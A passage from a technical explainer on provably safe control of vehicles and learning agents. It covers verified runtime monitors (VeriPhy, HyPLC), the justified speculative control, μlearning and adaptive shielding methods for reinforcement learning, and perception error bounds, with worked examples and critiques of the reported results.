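The percentages probably overstate the system's performance slightly. Seven tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM produced no logs because planning or control failed, and Ishii left these tasks out of the analysis. Failures were more common on sharp curves, so the excluded tasks were probably harder than average. He could not determine what caused the failures. He also corrected an error in the conference version, which had counted 41 AWSIM tasks as failed, presumably because of a fault in how he ran the batch. The correction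 did not change the conclusions.

### How much a few runs can establish

These experiments are good evidence that the method is workable. The corridor sandbox ran on cheap hardware within its time limit and let the robot come within a few centimetres of an obstacle, so it was not too strict to be useful. The simulations also measured how well the models fit, which a proof cannot do.

The runs provide very little evidence about how often such a vehicle would crash. By the calculation that Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths, 20 runs without a crash are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a crash probability of 14% per run. The runs also did not include the conditions in which the proof's assumptions are most likely to fail, such as rain, worn brakes or a dirty sensor. The case for safety rests on the proofs and the sensors for steps that pass the monitors, and so far on only a small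 amount of testing for steps that fail them.

In all three studies, hand-written programs or people did the driving. A trained network may propose unsafe actions more often than they did, and each rejected action interrupts the drive. How often that happens depends on the network and on what it learned while monitored.

### Other chains from proof to machine

VeriPhy has the longest proof, but *High-Assurance SPIRAL*, by Franchetti, Low and colleagues, put monitors on larger vehicles. The project took a robot model that KeYmaera X had proved safe, derived a monitor from it with ModelPlex and generated fast code from the monitor. The model allows for moving obstacles and guarantees that the robot does not collide while it is moving, though an obstacle may still run into it after it has stopped. For a vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second, with brakes of 5 metres per second squared and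 obstacles moving at up to 1 metre per second, the rule requires about 3.7 metres of space: 2.5 metres for braking, 1 metre for the obstacle's movement in the meantime, and the rest for acceleration and delay.

The monitor takes about 100 processor cycles, or some 30 billionths of a second. Franchetti and colleagues ran it on the Landshark, a small military robot, and on an American-built car, where it stopped a malicious operator from driving into an obstacle. VeriPhy assumes that the sensors are accurate, but they also checked this by comparing independent measurements such as satellite position and wheel rotation. On another robot, it took about 3 seconds to detect a wheel sensor that reported only half the true distance, and more than 6 minutes to detect one that was off by 5%.

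Apart from the missing proof about arithmetic and compilation, their guarantee also depends on the generator applying its rewriting rules correctly.

*HyPLC* (Garcia, Mitsch and Platzer, 2019) translates in both directions between hybrid programs and the code of programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other industrial equipment. Garcia and colleagues proved that the translation preserves safety, but the proof covers only source code and treats the controller's numbers as exact real numbers. They tested HyPLC on software for a water treatment testbed, whose switching levels engineers had set by trial. Their analysis in KeYmaera X showed that a tank could overflow or run dry because the code ignored how fast the water was flowing. They corrected the conditions, proved the new version safe and compared both versions with four days of recorded operation.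 The plant's valve and pump commands differed from the original program's in 439 episodes and from the verified program's in 238, mostly at start-up and around the switching levels. The verified program did not control the plant during the comparison.

ROSCoq and VeriDrone let users specify, prove and generate control software within the prover Coq. According to Bohrer and colleagues, they allow more freedom in writing verified controllers but do not derive monitors automatically, and their machine code is unverified. *A Component Based Hybrid Systems Verification and Implementation* presents a tool chain that also produces monitors for KeYmaera-style models, but its translation into C, though systematic, is unverified. The newer *Scalable Automated Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) builds on a general-purpose prover that can export software in several languages,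 but the exported code normally still has to go through an ordinary compiler. Of all these tools, only VeriPhy has a proof that extends from the equations of motion to machine code.

Probably not many people use it. The project page, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, lists two tests, the Raspberry Pi robot and AirSim. In 2019 the team was preparing to run its car monitors on real hardware, but the page lists no such test. Later work focused on constructive hybrid games, and *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2021) introduced a proof language for them called Kaisar.

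In the Autoware study, Ishii had to prove the properties again from scratch because recent releases of KeYmaera X no longer include tactics that the 2019 proofs relied on. VeriPhy starts from a proof script, so anyone rebuilding the 2019 car monitors with a current version of the prover would first have to repair the proofs.

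## How can an agent learn without leaving the proved-safe actions?

In the vehicle experiments, hand-written programs or people chose the actions. In 2018, Fulton and Platzer instead had a reinforcement-learning agent choose them. Under their method, justified speculative control (JSC), the controller monitor restricts the agent to proved-safe actions only while the observed motion fits the proved model. Otherwise the agent may take unproved actions, which Fulton and Platzer call speculation. They consider it justified because the proof that excluded those actions relied on a model that has turned out to be wrong.

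### The cruise-control model

Their model of the cruise-control car uses *g* for the gap to the car ahead and *w* for the rate at which the gap changes, which is negative while the follower is catching up:

```
brake       =  a := A
accelerate  =  ?(g + wT − BT²/2 ≥ (w − BT)²/2A);  a := −B
hold        =  ?(w = 0);  a := 0
plant       =  { g′ = w,  w′ = a,  c′ = 1  &  c ≤ T }
system      =  ((brake ∪ accelerate ∪ hold);  c := 0;  plant)*
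```

*A* is the rate at which braking pushes the cars apart, *B* is the rate at which accelerating pulls them together, and *T* is the longest time between two decisions. The safety condition is *g* ≥ 0. Fulton and Platzer's printed formula omits the instruction `c := 0`, presumably by oversight. Without it, a single motion could last longer than *T*, which would make the safety claim false.

The car must start with enough room to brake before it reaches the car ahead, so *g* ≥ *w*²/2*A*. This condition is also the invariant. Braking preserves it and requires no test, so the agent may always brake. The agent may accelerate only if the condition will still hold *T* seconds later.

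Suppose that *A* is 4 and *B* is 2 metres per second squared, *T* is 1 second, and the follower is closing in at 6 metres per second, so it needs 4.5 metres to brake. At a gap of 20 metres it may accelerate, because a second later it would be 13 metres away and closing at 8 metres per second, and would need 8 metres to brake. At a gap of 10 metres the monitor rejects acceleration, because a second later the follower would be only 3 metres away and closing at 8 metres per second. The monitor also rejects holding the relative speed, which the model permits only when *w* is exactly zero, so the follower can only brake.

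### One round of learning

JSC wraps an ordinary learning loop in two checks:

```
1  previous := start;  current := start;  action := nothing
2  repeat until the run is over:
3      if modelMonitor(previous, action, current):
4          action := choose from { a : controllerMonitor(a, current) }
5      else:
6          action := choose from all actions
7      previous := current
8      current := the state that follows the action
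9      update(previous, action, current)
```

Line 1 makes the previous and current states equal, so the model monitor passes in the first round. In later rounds, line 3 checks whether the last action was permitted and whether the model's equations can produce the motion that followed. If so, line 4 removes every action that fails the controller monitor, and the learner picks from the rest. Otherwise, line 6 lets the learner pick any action. Lines 7 and 8 carry out the action and observe the result, and line 9 updates the learner's Q-table or network.

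Fulton and Platzer's printed listing never stores the latest action for the monitor, so the monitor would check every step as if the agent had done nothing. Their formal definition of the learning process does use the latest action, as described above.

Suppose the follower has a gap of 20 metres and is closing at 6 metres per second. The learner may brake or accelerate, and it accelerates. The sensors then report a gap of 13 metres and a closing speed of 8, as the model predicted, so the checks stay in force. Accelerating again would leave a gap of 4 metres at a closing speed of 10, and the car would then need 12.5 metres to brake. The learner therefore has to brake, and the model predicts a gap of 7 metres and a closing speed of 4. If the sensors instead report a gap of 5 metres, the model monitor fails, and the learner is free to brake, hold or accelerate in the next round.

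### What the theorem guarantees

Fulton and Platzer call an environment accurately modelled if, whenever the model's controller could take an action in any state, the environment's next state is one that the model's differential equations can reach from there. The condition does not restrict what happens after a forbidden action.

The theorem guarantees that every state the agent reaches while learning is safe if the safety formula for the model is valid, the agent starts in a state that satisfies the starting assumptions, and the model accurately describes the environment.

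The argument is the same induction as in the corridor proof, except that a learner now chooses the actions. The invariant holds at the start. If it holds in some round and the last step fitted the model, the learner can pick only an action that the controller permits. Because the model of the environment is accurate, the motion that follows is one of the motions in the model. The safety proof established that any permitted action followed by any modelled motion preserves the invariant, so the invariant holds in the next round, and the next check of the model passes too.

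The theorem as printed does not list the model's accuracy among its premises, but that condition appears in its title and in the sentence after it. The theorem would be false without this condition, because the car ahead could reverse into the car following it.

The argument also requires the model monitor to accept every step that the model allows. Earlier uses did not require this, because in a sandbox a monitor that is stricter than the model only reduces efficiency. In JSC, a false alarm from the monitor removes the restrictions on the agent, which could then crash even in an environment that behaves exactly as modelled.

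With sensor noise, an exact model monitor would fail in nearly every cycle, so the agent would rarely be restricted to the proved-safe actions. On a real car, JSC would need a more tolerant check, such as VeriPhy's plant monitor or a model that includes the noise. Fulton and Platzer ran JSC only in simulation.

### Any learner will do

The proof requires the learner only to return an action from the set it received. The proof does not depend on the reward, the exploration strategy or the contents of the Q-table or network.

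The filter can test each action when there are only three, but not when the agent picks an acceleration from a continuous range. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), which builds on JSC, defines an action as a record of the choices that single out one run of the model's controller. Under this definition, a train that either brakes or accelerates has two actions, while a train with continuous control has one for every real number. A monitor can check whichever number the learner proposes.

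The theorem does not guarantee that the agent learns to drive well. Some algorithms provably converge to the best policy when there are finitely many states and actions, but Platzer (2019), in *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, points out that a physical machine has infinitely many states, too many to try even with endless experiments. Even if an agent inside JSC did converge, it would find only the best policy within the control envelope, so it could not learn a useful action that the envelope excludes, such as closing a large gap at constant speed.

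### When no safe action is left

Line 4 works only if at least one action passes the controller monitor. In the cruise-control model, braking always passes because it has no test. If braking also had a test, for example that the brakes must be below a certain temperature, every action could fail when the brakes were hot and the gap was short. The learner would then have no action to choose.

Fulton and Platzer handle an empty set of proved-safe actions differently in the program and in the theorem. The program assumes that the set is never empty. In the theorem, the learning process ends when the set is empty, so the claim that every state it reaches is safe remains true. But a real car keeps moving after the process ends, and the theorem does not show that its passengers are safe then. Fulton and Platzer remark that models in which the set can be empty are often faulty. Their follow-up a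 year later, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), explicitly requires every state to offer at least one action.

### From the learning agent to a finished policy

After training, engineers may want a fixed policy without the rest of the learning program. In Q-learning, this policy picks the action with the highest table entry in each state.

Choosing the action with the highest entry in a table that JSC has trained can be dangerous. Suppose all entries start at 0 and the agent loses points when the car falls behind. At a gap of 10 metres and a closing speed of 6 metres per second, the monitor never let the agent accelerate, so the entry for accelerating is still 0. The agent did try braking, and that entry may have dropped to −3. Accelerating now has the highest entry, so a car that follows the table will crash. The table doesn't reflect the penalty for crashing because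 the agent never crashed in training.

Fulton and Platzer extend the safety theorem to extracted policies if the engineer also supplies a fallback policy known to be safe. Keeping the controller monitor on has the same effect. In his slides on the method, Platzer calls the monitor useful during learning and crucial after deployment. In his 2019 paper, he calls it crucial only if it was absent during training, but still advises keeping it in either case because learning algorithms are hard to implement in a provably correct way.

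### Safe, and mostly far behind

To test the method, Fulton and Platzer divided the gaps and relative speeds into a grid and trained two Q-learning agents on it, one with JSC and one without. They ran each policy from all 12,848 grid states in which braking could still prevent a crash. In each run, the car crashed, fell so far behind that it lost the car ahead, or followed steadily. In a second experiment, the simulator cut the gap by 2 units with a probability of 5%, a disturbance the model does not allow for.

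| Environment | Training steps | JSC: crash | JSC: falls behind | JSC: steady | Q-learning: crash | Q-learning: falls behind | Q-learning: steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| As modelled | 10,000 | 0 | 12,538 | 310 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| As modelled | 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 5% errors | 1,000 | 3 | 12,539 | 306 | 10,950 | 1,745 | 153 |
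| 5% errors | 10,000 | 7 | 12,502 | 339 | 10,546 | 2,215 | 87 |
| 5% errors | 100,000 | 5 | 12,359 | 484 | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

Without errors, JSC never crashed from any of the 12,848 starting states. The theorem implies this, so the result mainly confirms that the program matches the mathematics. Learning also contributed very little to the result after 1,000 steps. The table has at least 38,500 entries, three for every starting state, and if a training step is a single action, 1,000 steps can fill fewer than 3% of them. In the remaining states, the monitor or the fallback must have kept the car safe.

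The policy was not good at following a car. After 1,000 steps it fell behind from 98% of the starting states, and after 100,000 steps from 96%. A car that always brakes would do almost as well, never crashing and falling behind from 12,848 starting states.

Fulton and Platzer write that JSC encountered "significantly fewer fall-behind states and more steady states" than ordinary Q-learning, but their own table contradicts the claim about fall-behind states. After 1,000 steps, JSC fell behind from 12,559 states and ordinary Q-learning from only 2,162, and the other two rows are similar. The claim still fails when crashes, which gave Q-learning fewer chances to fall behind, are excluded. Of the starts that did not end in a crash, both methods fell behind in 96 to 98% at every stage of training. With the sandbox, starts that would have ended in a crash ended in falling behind instead.

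With more training, the number of starting states from which JSC followed steadily rose from 289 to 473. The count for ordinary Q-learning rose from 42 to 95, then fell to 72, so JSC's count was three to seven times as high. These results support Fulton and Platzer's suggestion that the proved restrictions make learning more efficient, but the evidence is thin. The paper gives one number for each setting, with no spread across repeated runs, and even JSC succeeded from fewer than 4% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer leave stronger learning algorithms to future work.

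Platzer argues that a monitor should speed up learning because it immediately identifies the action that endangers the agent, whereas an ordinary agent has to crash first and then work out which of its earlier actions was to blame. A later experiment by Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, reported in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), complicates this account. Using a video game rather than cruise control, they penalised an agent for proposing actions that the monitor rejected. The penalty lowered the agent's overall performance and did not steer it away from unsafe states. The gains in the table come from restricting the agent's choices, which is a different intervention from penalising its proposals.

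### When the simulator breaks the model

With injected errors, JSC's policy crashed from 3, 7 and 5 starting states. Fulton and Platzer describe this as fewer than 10 of 20,000 possible states, although each row of the table adds up to 12,848. The larger number may include the states they had excluded. They attribute all of these crashes to the injected errors, which is plausible. In the example above, a car closing at 6 metres per second with a gap of 5 metres has just enough room to brake. If the gap suddenly shrinks to 3 metres, the car cannot avoid a crash.

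The theorem does not cover these runs, and their low crash count is not a weaker version of its guarantee. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Platzer and Fulton themselves write that a safety argument may not ignore a disturbance just because its probability is only 5%. If such a disturbance has an independent 5% chance of occurring at each decision, a drive with 100 decisions has a more than 99% chance of including at least one.

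Fulton and Platzer also tried a variant, JSCQ, that gives the agent a different goal after a model violation. The goal in the ordinary version was to avoid hitting the car ahead, according to their slides. For JSCQ, they turned the model monitor, which normally returns true or false, into a number measuring how far the observation is from the model's prediction. If the model predicts a gap of 7 metres and the sensors report 5, the distance could be 2. While the observations violate the model, the agent earns reward for making this number small, which should lead it back to states where the proof applies.

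| Perturbation | Crashing states, JSC | Crashing states, JSCQ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

Fulton and Platzer conclude that the two versions do equally well under small perturbations and that JSCQ does better under larger ones. The slides give 24 instead of 34 for the last entry, so one of the two numbers is a misprint, and the advantage at 50% is either about a sixth or about two fifths. Fulton and Platzer again report no spread across runs. In the earlier table, JSC's crash count under 5% errors moved between 3 and 7 with no trend during training. Differences of one or two states between the methods therefore mean nothing, and the difference of seven may not mean much either.

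It is also unclear how the new reward could have helped in this test, because the simulator shifted the gap at random, whatever the car did. If the reward depends on the mismatch in each step, no action can prevent the next shift, and the reward can at most discourage actions that the model forbids. The method makes more sense where the agent's own behaviour causes the mismatch, for instance when it drives through a bend so fast that the tyres slide.

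The reward also measures agreement with the model rather than safety. A car that is already too close to stop in time may hit the car ahead exactly as the equations predict, leaving a mismatch of zero. Two years later, Fulton and colleagues wrote that the method seems to work when errors are small and intermittent but is "not a particularly principled approach".

### Should a violation unlock every action?

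After a model violation, VeriPhy's program exits with a report, and Mitsch and Platzer recommend a fail-safe action such as stopping. JSC instead lets the agent choose from more actions than it could before the violation.

Fulton and Platzer's slides argue that a monitor should not keep enforcing its restrictions once the sensors have contradicted the model. Their example is a car that meets an obstacle missing from its model. The action that was proved safe in the model leads straight into the obstacle, and an action that the monitor forbids might avoid it. Stopping is not always safe either, because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger.

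But parts of the model can still be right after an observation violates it. In the worked example, the sensors reported a gap of 5 metres where the model predicted 7, with the cars closing at 4 metres per second. The follower needs only 2 metres to brake, so the invariant still holds. If it brakes, it comes to relative rest 3 metres behind the other car, provided nothing else goes wrong. Under JSC it may also accelerate, which would reduce the gap to zero within a second, with the cars then closing at 6 metres per second. JSC would lift the restrictions even if the car ahead had sped up and the gap were larger than predicted.

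Lifting the restrictions also lets the agent take the actions it has learned least about. The monitor had kept it from trying these actions in these states, so their Q-table entries still have their initial values. The agent would start experimenting just when the situation had become unfamiliar.

In the cruise-control experiments, the extra freedom to speculate could not have prevented any crash, because braking was always permitted and leaves a larger gap at every later moment than accelerating or holding speed. The experiments also did not include an agent that brakes after every violation until the invariant holds again, so they cannot show whether speculation is better than a fallback.

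A more cautious rule would check the invariant first. If it still holds, the agent could stay inside the control envelope, because the proof applies from the current state onwards as long as the model fits from now on. Prebet and colleagues made a similar choice for their highway networks. If the invariant has failed, the proof no longer guarantees safety. A learned recovery manoeuvre might then work better than a fixed fallback, but the agent should have practised it in a simulator.

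Sometimes no action satisfies every rule. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that runs a pump in a mine. The agent must pump when the water is high and must not pump when there is methane. The designers assumed that high water and methane never occur together, and when they do, the rules conflict. The study compares four filters for this case. One drops the water rule, and another drops the methane rule. The third enforces both rules wherever it can and otherwise allows whatever the agent chooses, as JSC does. The fourth detects that the assumption has failed, repairs the rules and computes a new filter while the system runs. The first two require somebody to decide in advance whether flooding or an explosion is worse, which seems preferable to leaving that decision to a trained network.

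Fulton and Platzer claim no guarantee for the speculative mode. In *Safe AI for CPS*, they call it a best-effort attempt and note that if the model is wrong, safety holds only when the deviation is bounded. In their 2019 follow-up, they list JSC among the methods that offer no formal guarantee once the modelling assumptions fail.

When engineers can bound the deviation, they can include it in the model before the proof, as Mitsch and Platzer did for the water tank. *Safe AI for CPS* does this for a car that approaches an obstacle and whose acceleration may differ from the command by up to *d*. Its braking distance from speed *v* grows from *v*²/2*B* to *v*²/2(*B* − *d*), where *B* is the commanded braking. At 20 metres per second, with *B* at 5 metres per second squared and *d* at 1, the agent has to keep 50 metres from the obstacle instead of 40. But braking that is weaker than commanded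 by up to *d* no longer counts as a model violation, so the restrictions stay in place and the theorem still applies.

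## What if the right model is unknown, or the agent sees only images?

A car that allows for weak brakes has to leave extra room even if its brakes turn out to be perfect. In their 2019 follow-up to JSC, Fulton and Platzer start the agent with several possible models and let it rule out the wrong ones, so that it can act less cautiously. The agent still has to know its position and speed exactly. A second extension, from 2020, gives the agent only images and uses a trained object detector to locate objects.

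### Changing a model together with its proof

Each candidate model needs its own safety proof. To avoid writing every proof by hand, Fulton and Platzer transform models they have already proved safe. A verification-preserving model update takes a safety formula and the tactic that proves it, and returns a new formula and a tactic that proves it.

The simplest update replaces an unknown parameter with its measured value. For a car with unknown braking strength *B*, the proof has three steps: assume the starting conditions, apply the loop rule with the invariant that the distance exceeds *v*²/(2*B*), and leave the remaining cases to KeYmaera X's automation. If measurements show that *B* is 4, the update replaces *B* with 4 in both the model and the proof tactic.

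Another update adds a disturbance to the equations of motion, tightens the tests on the controller's actions to match, and adjusts the proof. A third changes the model so that a stationary obstacle moves in a circle, and requires the car to avoid the whole circle. The most ambitious update needs no initial model. It uses recorded runs and a safety condition to compute linear differential equations that fit the data, a controller, and a proof. The proof shows that the controller is safe if the fitted equations are right, but the equations could be wrong about situations that the recordings do not include.

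### Two candidate braking forces

Fulton and Platzer's learning algorithm, μlearning, gives each candidate model its own controller monitor and model monitor. In each round, the agent discards every model whose model monitor rejects the last step, then chooses among the actions that pass the controller monitors of all remaining models.

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second. It can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared or brake, and it decides once a second. The engineers do not know whether braking slows it at 4 or 2 metres per second squared, so they supply a model for each.

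| | Strong brakes (4) | Weak brakes (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Room needed to brake now | 50 m | 100 m |
| Room needed to accelerate for a second and then brake | 81.5 m | 142 m |
| Prediction after braking for a second from 105 m | 87 m, 16 m/s | 86 m, 18 m/s |

At 105 metres, accelerating is safe under the strong-brake model but not under the weak-brake model, so the car may only brake. A second later, the sensors measure a distance of 87 metres and a speed of 16 metres per second. These readings are inconsistent with the weak-brake model, so the agent discards it. Accelerating from 16 metres per second requires 57.5 metres with strong brakes and 98 with weak ones. The car may therefore accelerate now, which it could not do if the agent still had to allow for weak brakes.

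At 300 metres, both models permit acceleration and predict the same motion for it. An agent that only accelerated would learn nothing about its brakes until it had to use them. Fulton and Platzer therefore add a variant that sometimes forces an action that can rule out a model. They prove that the wrong models are almost surely eliminated eventually if, in every state, there is for each wrong model an action that is safe under all candidates and rules that model out. This condition is demanding, and even a stationary car violates it, because both models predict that the car stays put when it brakes.

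### A correct model must be on the list

The safety theorem guarantees that every state the agent reaches is safe if one of the candidate models has a safety proof and accurately describes the environment. The agent does not need to know which one. The proof is by induction. The accurate model's monitor accepts every step, so the agent never discards that model. The agent takes only actions that are safe under all remaining models, so the accurate model's safety proof covers the next state.

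This assumption is weaker than JSC's, which needed its only model to be right, but it can still fail. Suppose the brakes deliver 3 metres per second squared. After one second of braking, the car travels at 17 metres per second, and the agent discards both models. Fulton and Platzer's program then permits every action, because an empty list contains no model under which an action could be unsafe. If the brakes deliver only 1.5, the car needs 133 metres to stop, so with 105 metres left it can no longer avoid the crash when the agent makes its first observation. Sensor noise can also make an exact monitor reject the accurate model, and the agent never restores a discarded model.

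The theorem also assumes that in every state at least one action is safe under all remaining models. In the example, braking is such an action. But if one candidate model has a pedestrian stepping left and another has the same pedestrian stepping right, the two models may together forbid every action.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on cruise control. In each episode, the simulator multiplied the car's acceleration by an unknown constant factor chosen at random. Over 1,000 training episodes of at most 100 steps, μlearning never crashed, while JSC crashed 204 times and collected much less reward. By design, JSC's single model did not match the simulator, whereas μlearning could select the right factor. The result therefore mainly shows the benefit of having a correct model among the candidates.

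In a second task, a car had to cross an intersection with another car in it and then avoid a pedestrian who might step onto a crosswalk. The agent restored the full list of models at the start of each subtask. Fulton and Platzer give no crash counts for this task. They translated the monitors into Python by hand in all the experiments, so the runs did not use VeriPhy's verified chain.

### Narrowing a range instead of a list

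A single model that allows any braking strength between 2 and 4 metres per second squared would cover the car whose brakes deliver 3, but the car would always have to leave enough distance for the weakest brakes. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, by Feng, Zhu, Platzer and Laurent, avoids this. Engineers prove the safety of one model in which the braking strength is unknown and the controller knows only a lower bound for it. The proof holds for every correct bound, so the agent can raise the bound while it drives. If the car commands 4 metres per second squared and is guaranteed only half of that, it must allow 100 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If measurements show that it will get at least 80%, it needs only 62.5 metres.

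The measurements may be noisy. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second squared, and the bound is allowed to be wrong with a probability of one in ten million. After a single measurement, the agent must add a margin of about 1.56 metres per second squared to the measured value. If it averages 25 measurements, the margin falls to 0.31.

In the paper's main example, a train runs on a track of unknown slope. Older measurements were taken elsewhere on the track, so the bound must also allow for how much the slope may have changed since then. A learned policy chooses which measurements to combine, but it must do so without seeing their values, because otherwise it could measure ten times and keep the most favourable result.

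Each new bound uses up part of a fixed budget for the probability of failure. The theorem guarantees that the whole run is safe with probability at least one minus that budget. When the budget is used up, the agent keeps its last bounds and may continue indefinitely.

Feng and colleagues compared this adaptive shield with a fixed JSC-style shield and with an unshielded agent. The table gives averages over three runs, and higher returns are better.

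| Task | Return, no shield | Training crashes, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 111 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Trains on irregular tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 103 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Trains on regular tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 94 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 326 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 987 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

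Neither shield allowed a crash, but the permitted crash probability was one in ten million per episode for most tasks, far too small for these runs to test. The adaptive shield recovered most of the return lost with the fixed shield, and the robot could not find the bridge when using the fixed one. KeYmaera X proved 27 of the 32 proof obligations with little or no help, and an experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour.

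Engineers must now know the form of the equations, the distribution of the noise and, for the train, how quickly the slope can change. Only the agent's measurements of the unknown quantity are noisy, and the monitor still reads position and speed exactly.

### From an image to a few positions

In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hunt, Fulton and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent can read these quantities directly. A proof about collisions needs only the positions of the objects that matter for safety, not the thousands of pixels in a camera image, so they train an object detector before reinforcement learning starts and put it between the image and the controller monitor.

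The detector is a small neural network that estimates, for each location in the image, the probability that an object of a given kind has its centre there. It reports an object wherever this probability is at least 50% and no neighbouring location has a higher one. Hunt and colleagues generated the training images from only one picture of each object and one background, by pasting the objects onto the background at random places, with rotations and reflections.

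In each round, the learner receives the whole image and proposes an action. The detector extracts object positions from the image, and a controller monitor derived from a KeYmaera X proof checks the action against them. If the action fails the check, the program picks one at random from the actions that pass. The detector doesn't track objects that affect only the reward. The learner can still discover them from the image, so nobody has to label them.

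Hunt and colleagues also prove that a learner that converges to the best policy will converge to the best safe policy when it runs inside this filter. The filter in effect creates a new environment where each forbidden action has the effect of a random permitted one, and the best policy there is the best safe policy in the original environment. The proof assumes that the learner also converges in the new environment, which deep learning methods generally don't guarantee.

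### What the detector has to get right

The main assumption about the detector is that it reports every relevant object within a distance ε of its true position. The dL model can then include the error as a margin. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and decides ten times a second. To hold its speed for one more cycle and then brake, it needs 11 metres. If the detector locates both the car and the obstacle to within 25 centimetres, the distance between them can be wrong by 50, so the monitor requires 11.5. (The paper's printed formula subtracts the two positions in the wrong order, which puts the obstacle behind the car.)

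The theorem is about the detected positions, and its proof assumes not only this error bound but also that those positions move exactly as the model's equations allow. A detector whose error varies from image to image violates the second assumption. Suppose the car is 11.6 metres away and the detector reports exactly that, so the monitor lets the car hold its speed. In the next cycle the car is 10.6 metres away, but the detector reports 10.3, an error within the allowance. The monitor now requires 10.5 metres even for braking, so no action passes, and the program has no rule for that case. The car is not in danger, because it needs only 10 metres to brake. Engineers could fix this by always permitting the brakes and proving the invariant for the true positions, using the margin only to decide when other actions are safe.

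No margin helps if the detector misses an object altogether, because the monitor then checks the action against an incomplete list. This method also leaves out JSC's model monitor, so the program does not check whether the motion still fits the model. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems to satisfy". That is fair for their test scenes, where the objects always have the same size and the detector was trained on copies of them. For a camera on a foggy road, most of the difficulty is in meeting the first assumption. They recommend testing the detector against adversarial inputs as a next step.

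### Four tasks with pictures

Hunt and colleagues compared their method with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used deep reinforcement-learning algorithm that is also the learner inside their filter. In the first task, the agent collects X symbols and avoids O symbols. The second is cruise control, and the third is finding a goal among obstacles. In the fourth, the agent earns reward for cleaning up messes, and hitting an obstacle replaces it with new messes, so collisions can increase its reward. The table gives medians over at least four runs.

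| Task | Reward, PPO | Unsafe actions, PPO | Reward, with filter | Unsafe actions, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and O | 10.5 | 7,500 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 13,983 | 967 | 0 |
| Goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 3,733 | 0.228 | 0 |
| Messes | −0.25 | 3,819 | −0.225 | 0 |

The filter reduced reward by almost nothing in any task and nearly doubled it in cruise control. Neither agent learned to perform well in the last two tasks, so the similar rewards there are weak evidence that safety requires little loss of reward. The zeros show that the detector was good enough for these simple drawings. Hunt and colleagues did not compare their filter with any other safe-learning method.

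### Measuring the error instead of assuming it

More recent work estimates how wrong a trained perception module can be, often with conformal prediction, which turns errors on labelled test images into an error bound for new ones. With 99 test images, there is at least a 95% probability that the error on the next image is no larger than the 95th-smallest test error, provided that the new image comes from the same source as the others. For a bound that holds with 95% probability across all 100 decisions in a drive, adding up the chances of failure gives a minimum of 1,999 test images. The guarantee no longer applies if the car enters weather that is missing from those images.

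A single error bound for all situations is also too loose for many of them. A detector may be off by 3 metres for distant objects and by 20 centimetres for near ones, and a car that always allowed for 3 metres could hardly park. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lets the bound vary with the system's state and obtains tighter safety guarantees for a simulated car that has to climb a hill. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the method to a tenth-scale racing car that uses a laser scanner.

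Such a bound could supply the ε in Hunt and colleagues' margin, giving a guarantee with a stated probability, like that of the adaptive shield. These two studies instead combine the bound with reachability analysis, which computes the states a system can reach. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) also uses reachability analysis and assumes the worst possible estimation error at every moment, but its guarantee ends at a fixed time. *GUARDIAN* (2026) is closer to a sandbox. It filters the actions of a controller that relies on a neural state estimate, and it assumes an error bound that engineers determine by calibration after training.

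*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts from a controller proved safe with perfect perception and looks for a modified one that stays safe with the real perception module, for instance when fog hides the lane markings. The new controller should also interfere as little as possible.

The camera is hard to put into a proof because no formula describes how a scene becomes an image. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces it with a generative model that produces an image from the system's state and a random input that represents conditions such as light and weather. Existing verification methods can then treat the whole loop as if the controller read the state directly. But a proof about generated images covers a real camera only if the generator can produce everything the camera might see. *Conformal Safety Shielding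 for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) raises a similar objection to an earlier, simpler substitute for a vision system. The developers of that substitute had checked its accuracy only by experiment.

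## Can the neural network itself be proved safe?

A sandbox checks a network's decisions one at a time while the machine runs. Engineers could instead prove before release that the network never makes an unsafe decision, and then run it without the checks. For years, tools have been able to bound a trained network's output, but those bounds do not show where the machine will end up. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, solve this problem with a method called VerSAILLE, which takes a control envelope already proved safe in KeYmaera X and turns the proof into a condition on the network alone.

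### One condition for the network

With VerSAILLE, engineers use a network verifier, a program that analyses a trained network's weights, to check whether the network's output passes the envelope's controller monitor in every state that satisfies the invariant.

A tiny network for the corridor robot shows what an answer involves. Suppose it computes the speed from the distance *d* as

*v* = 25 − max(0, 25 − 4*d*).

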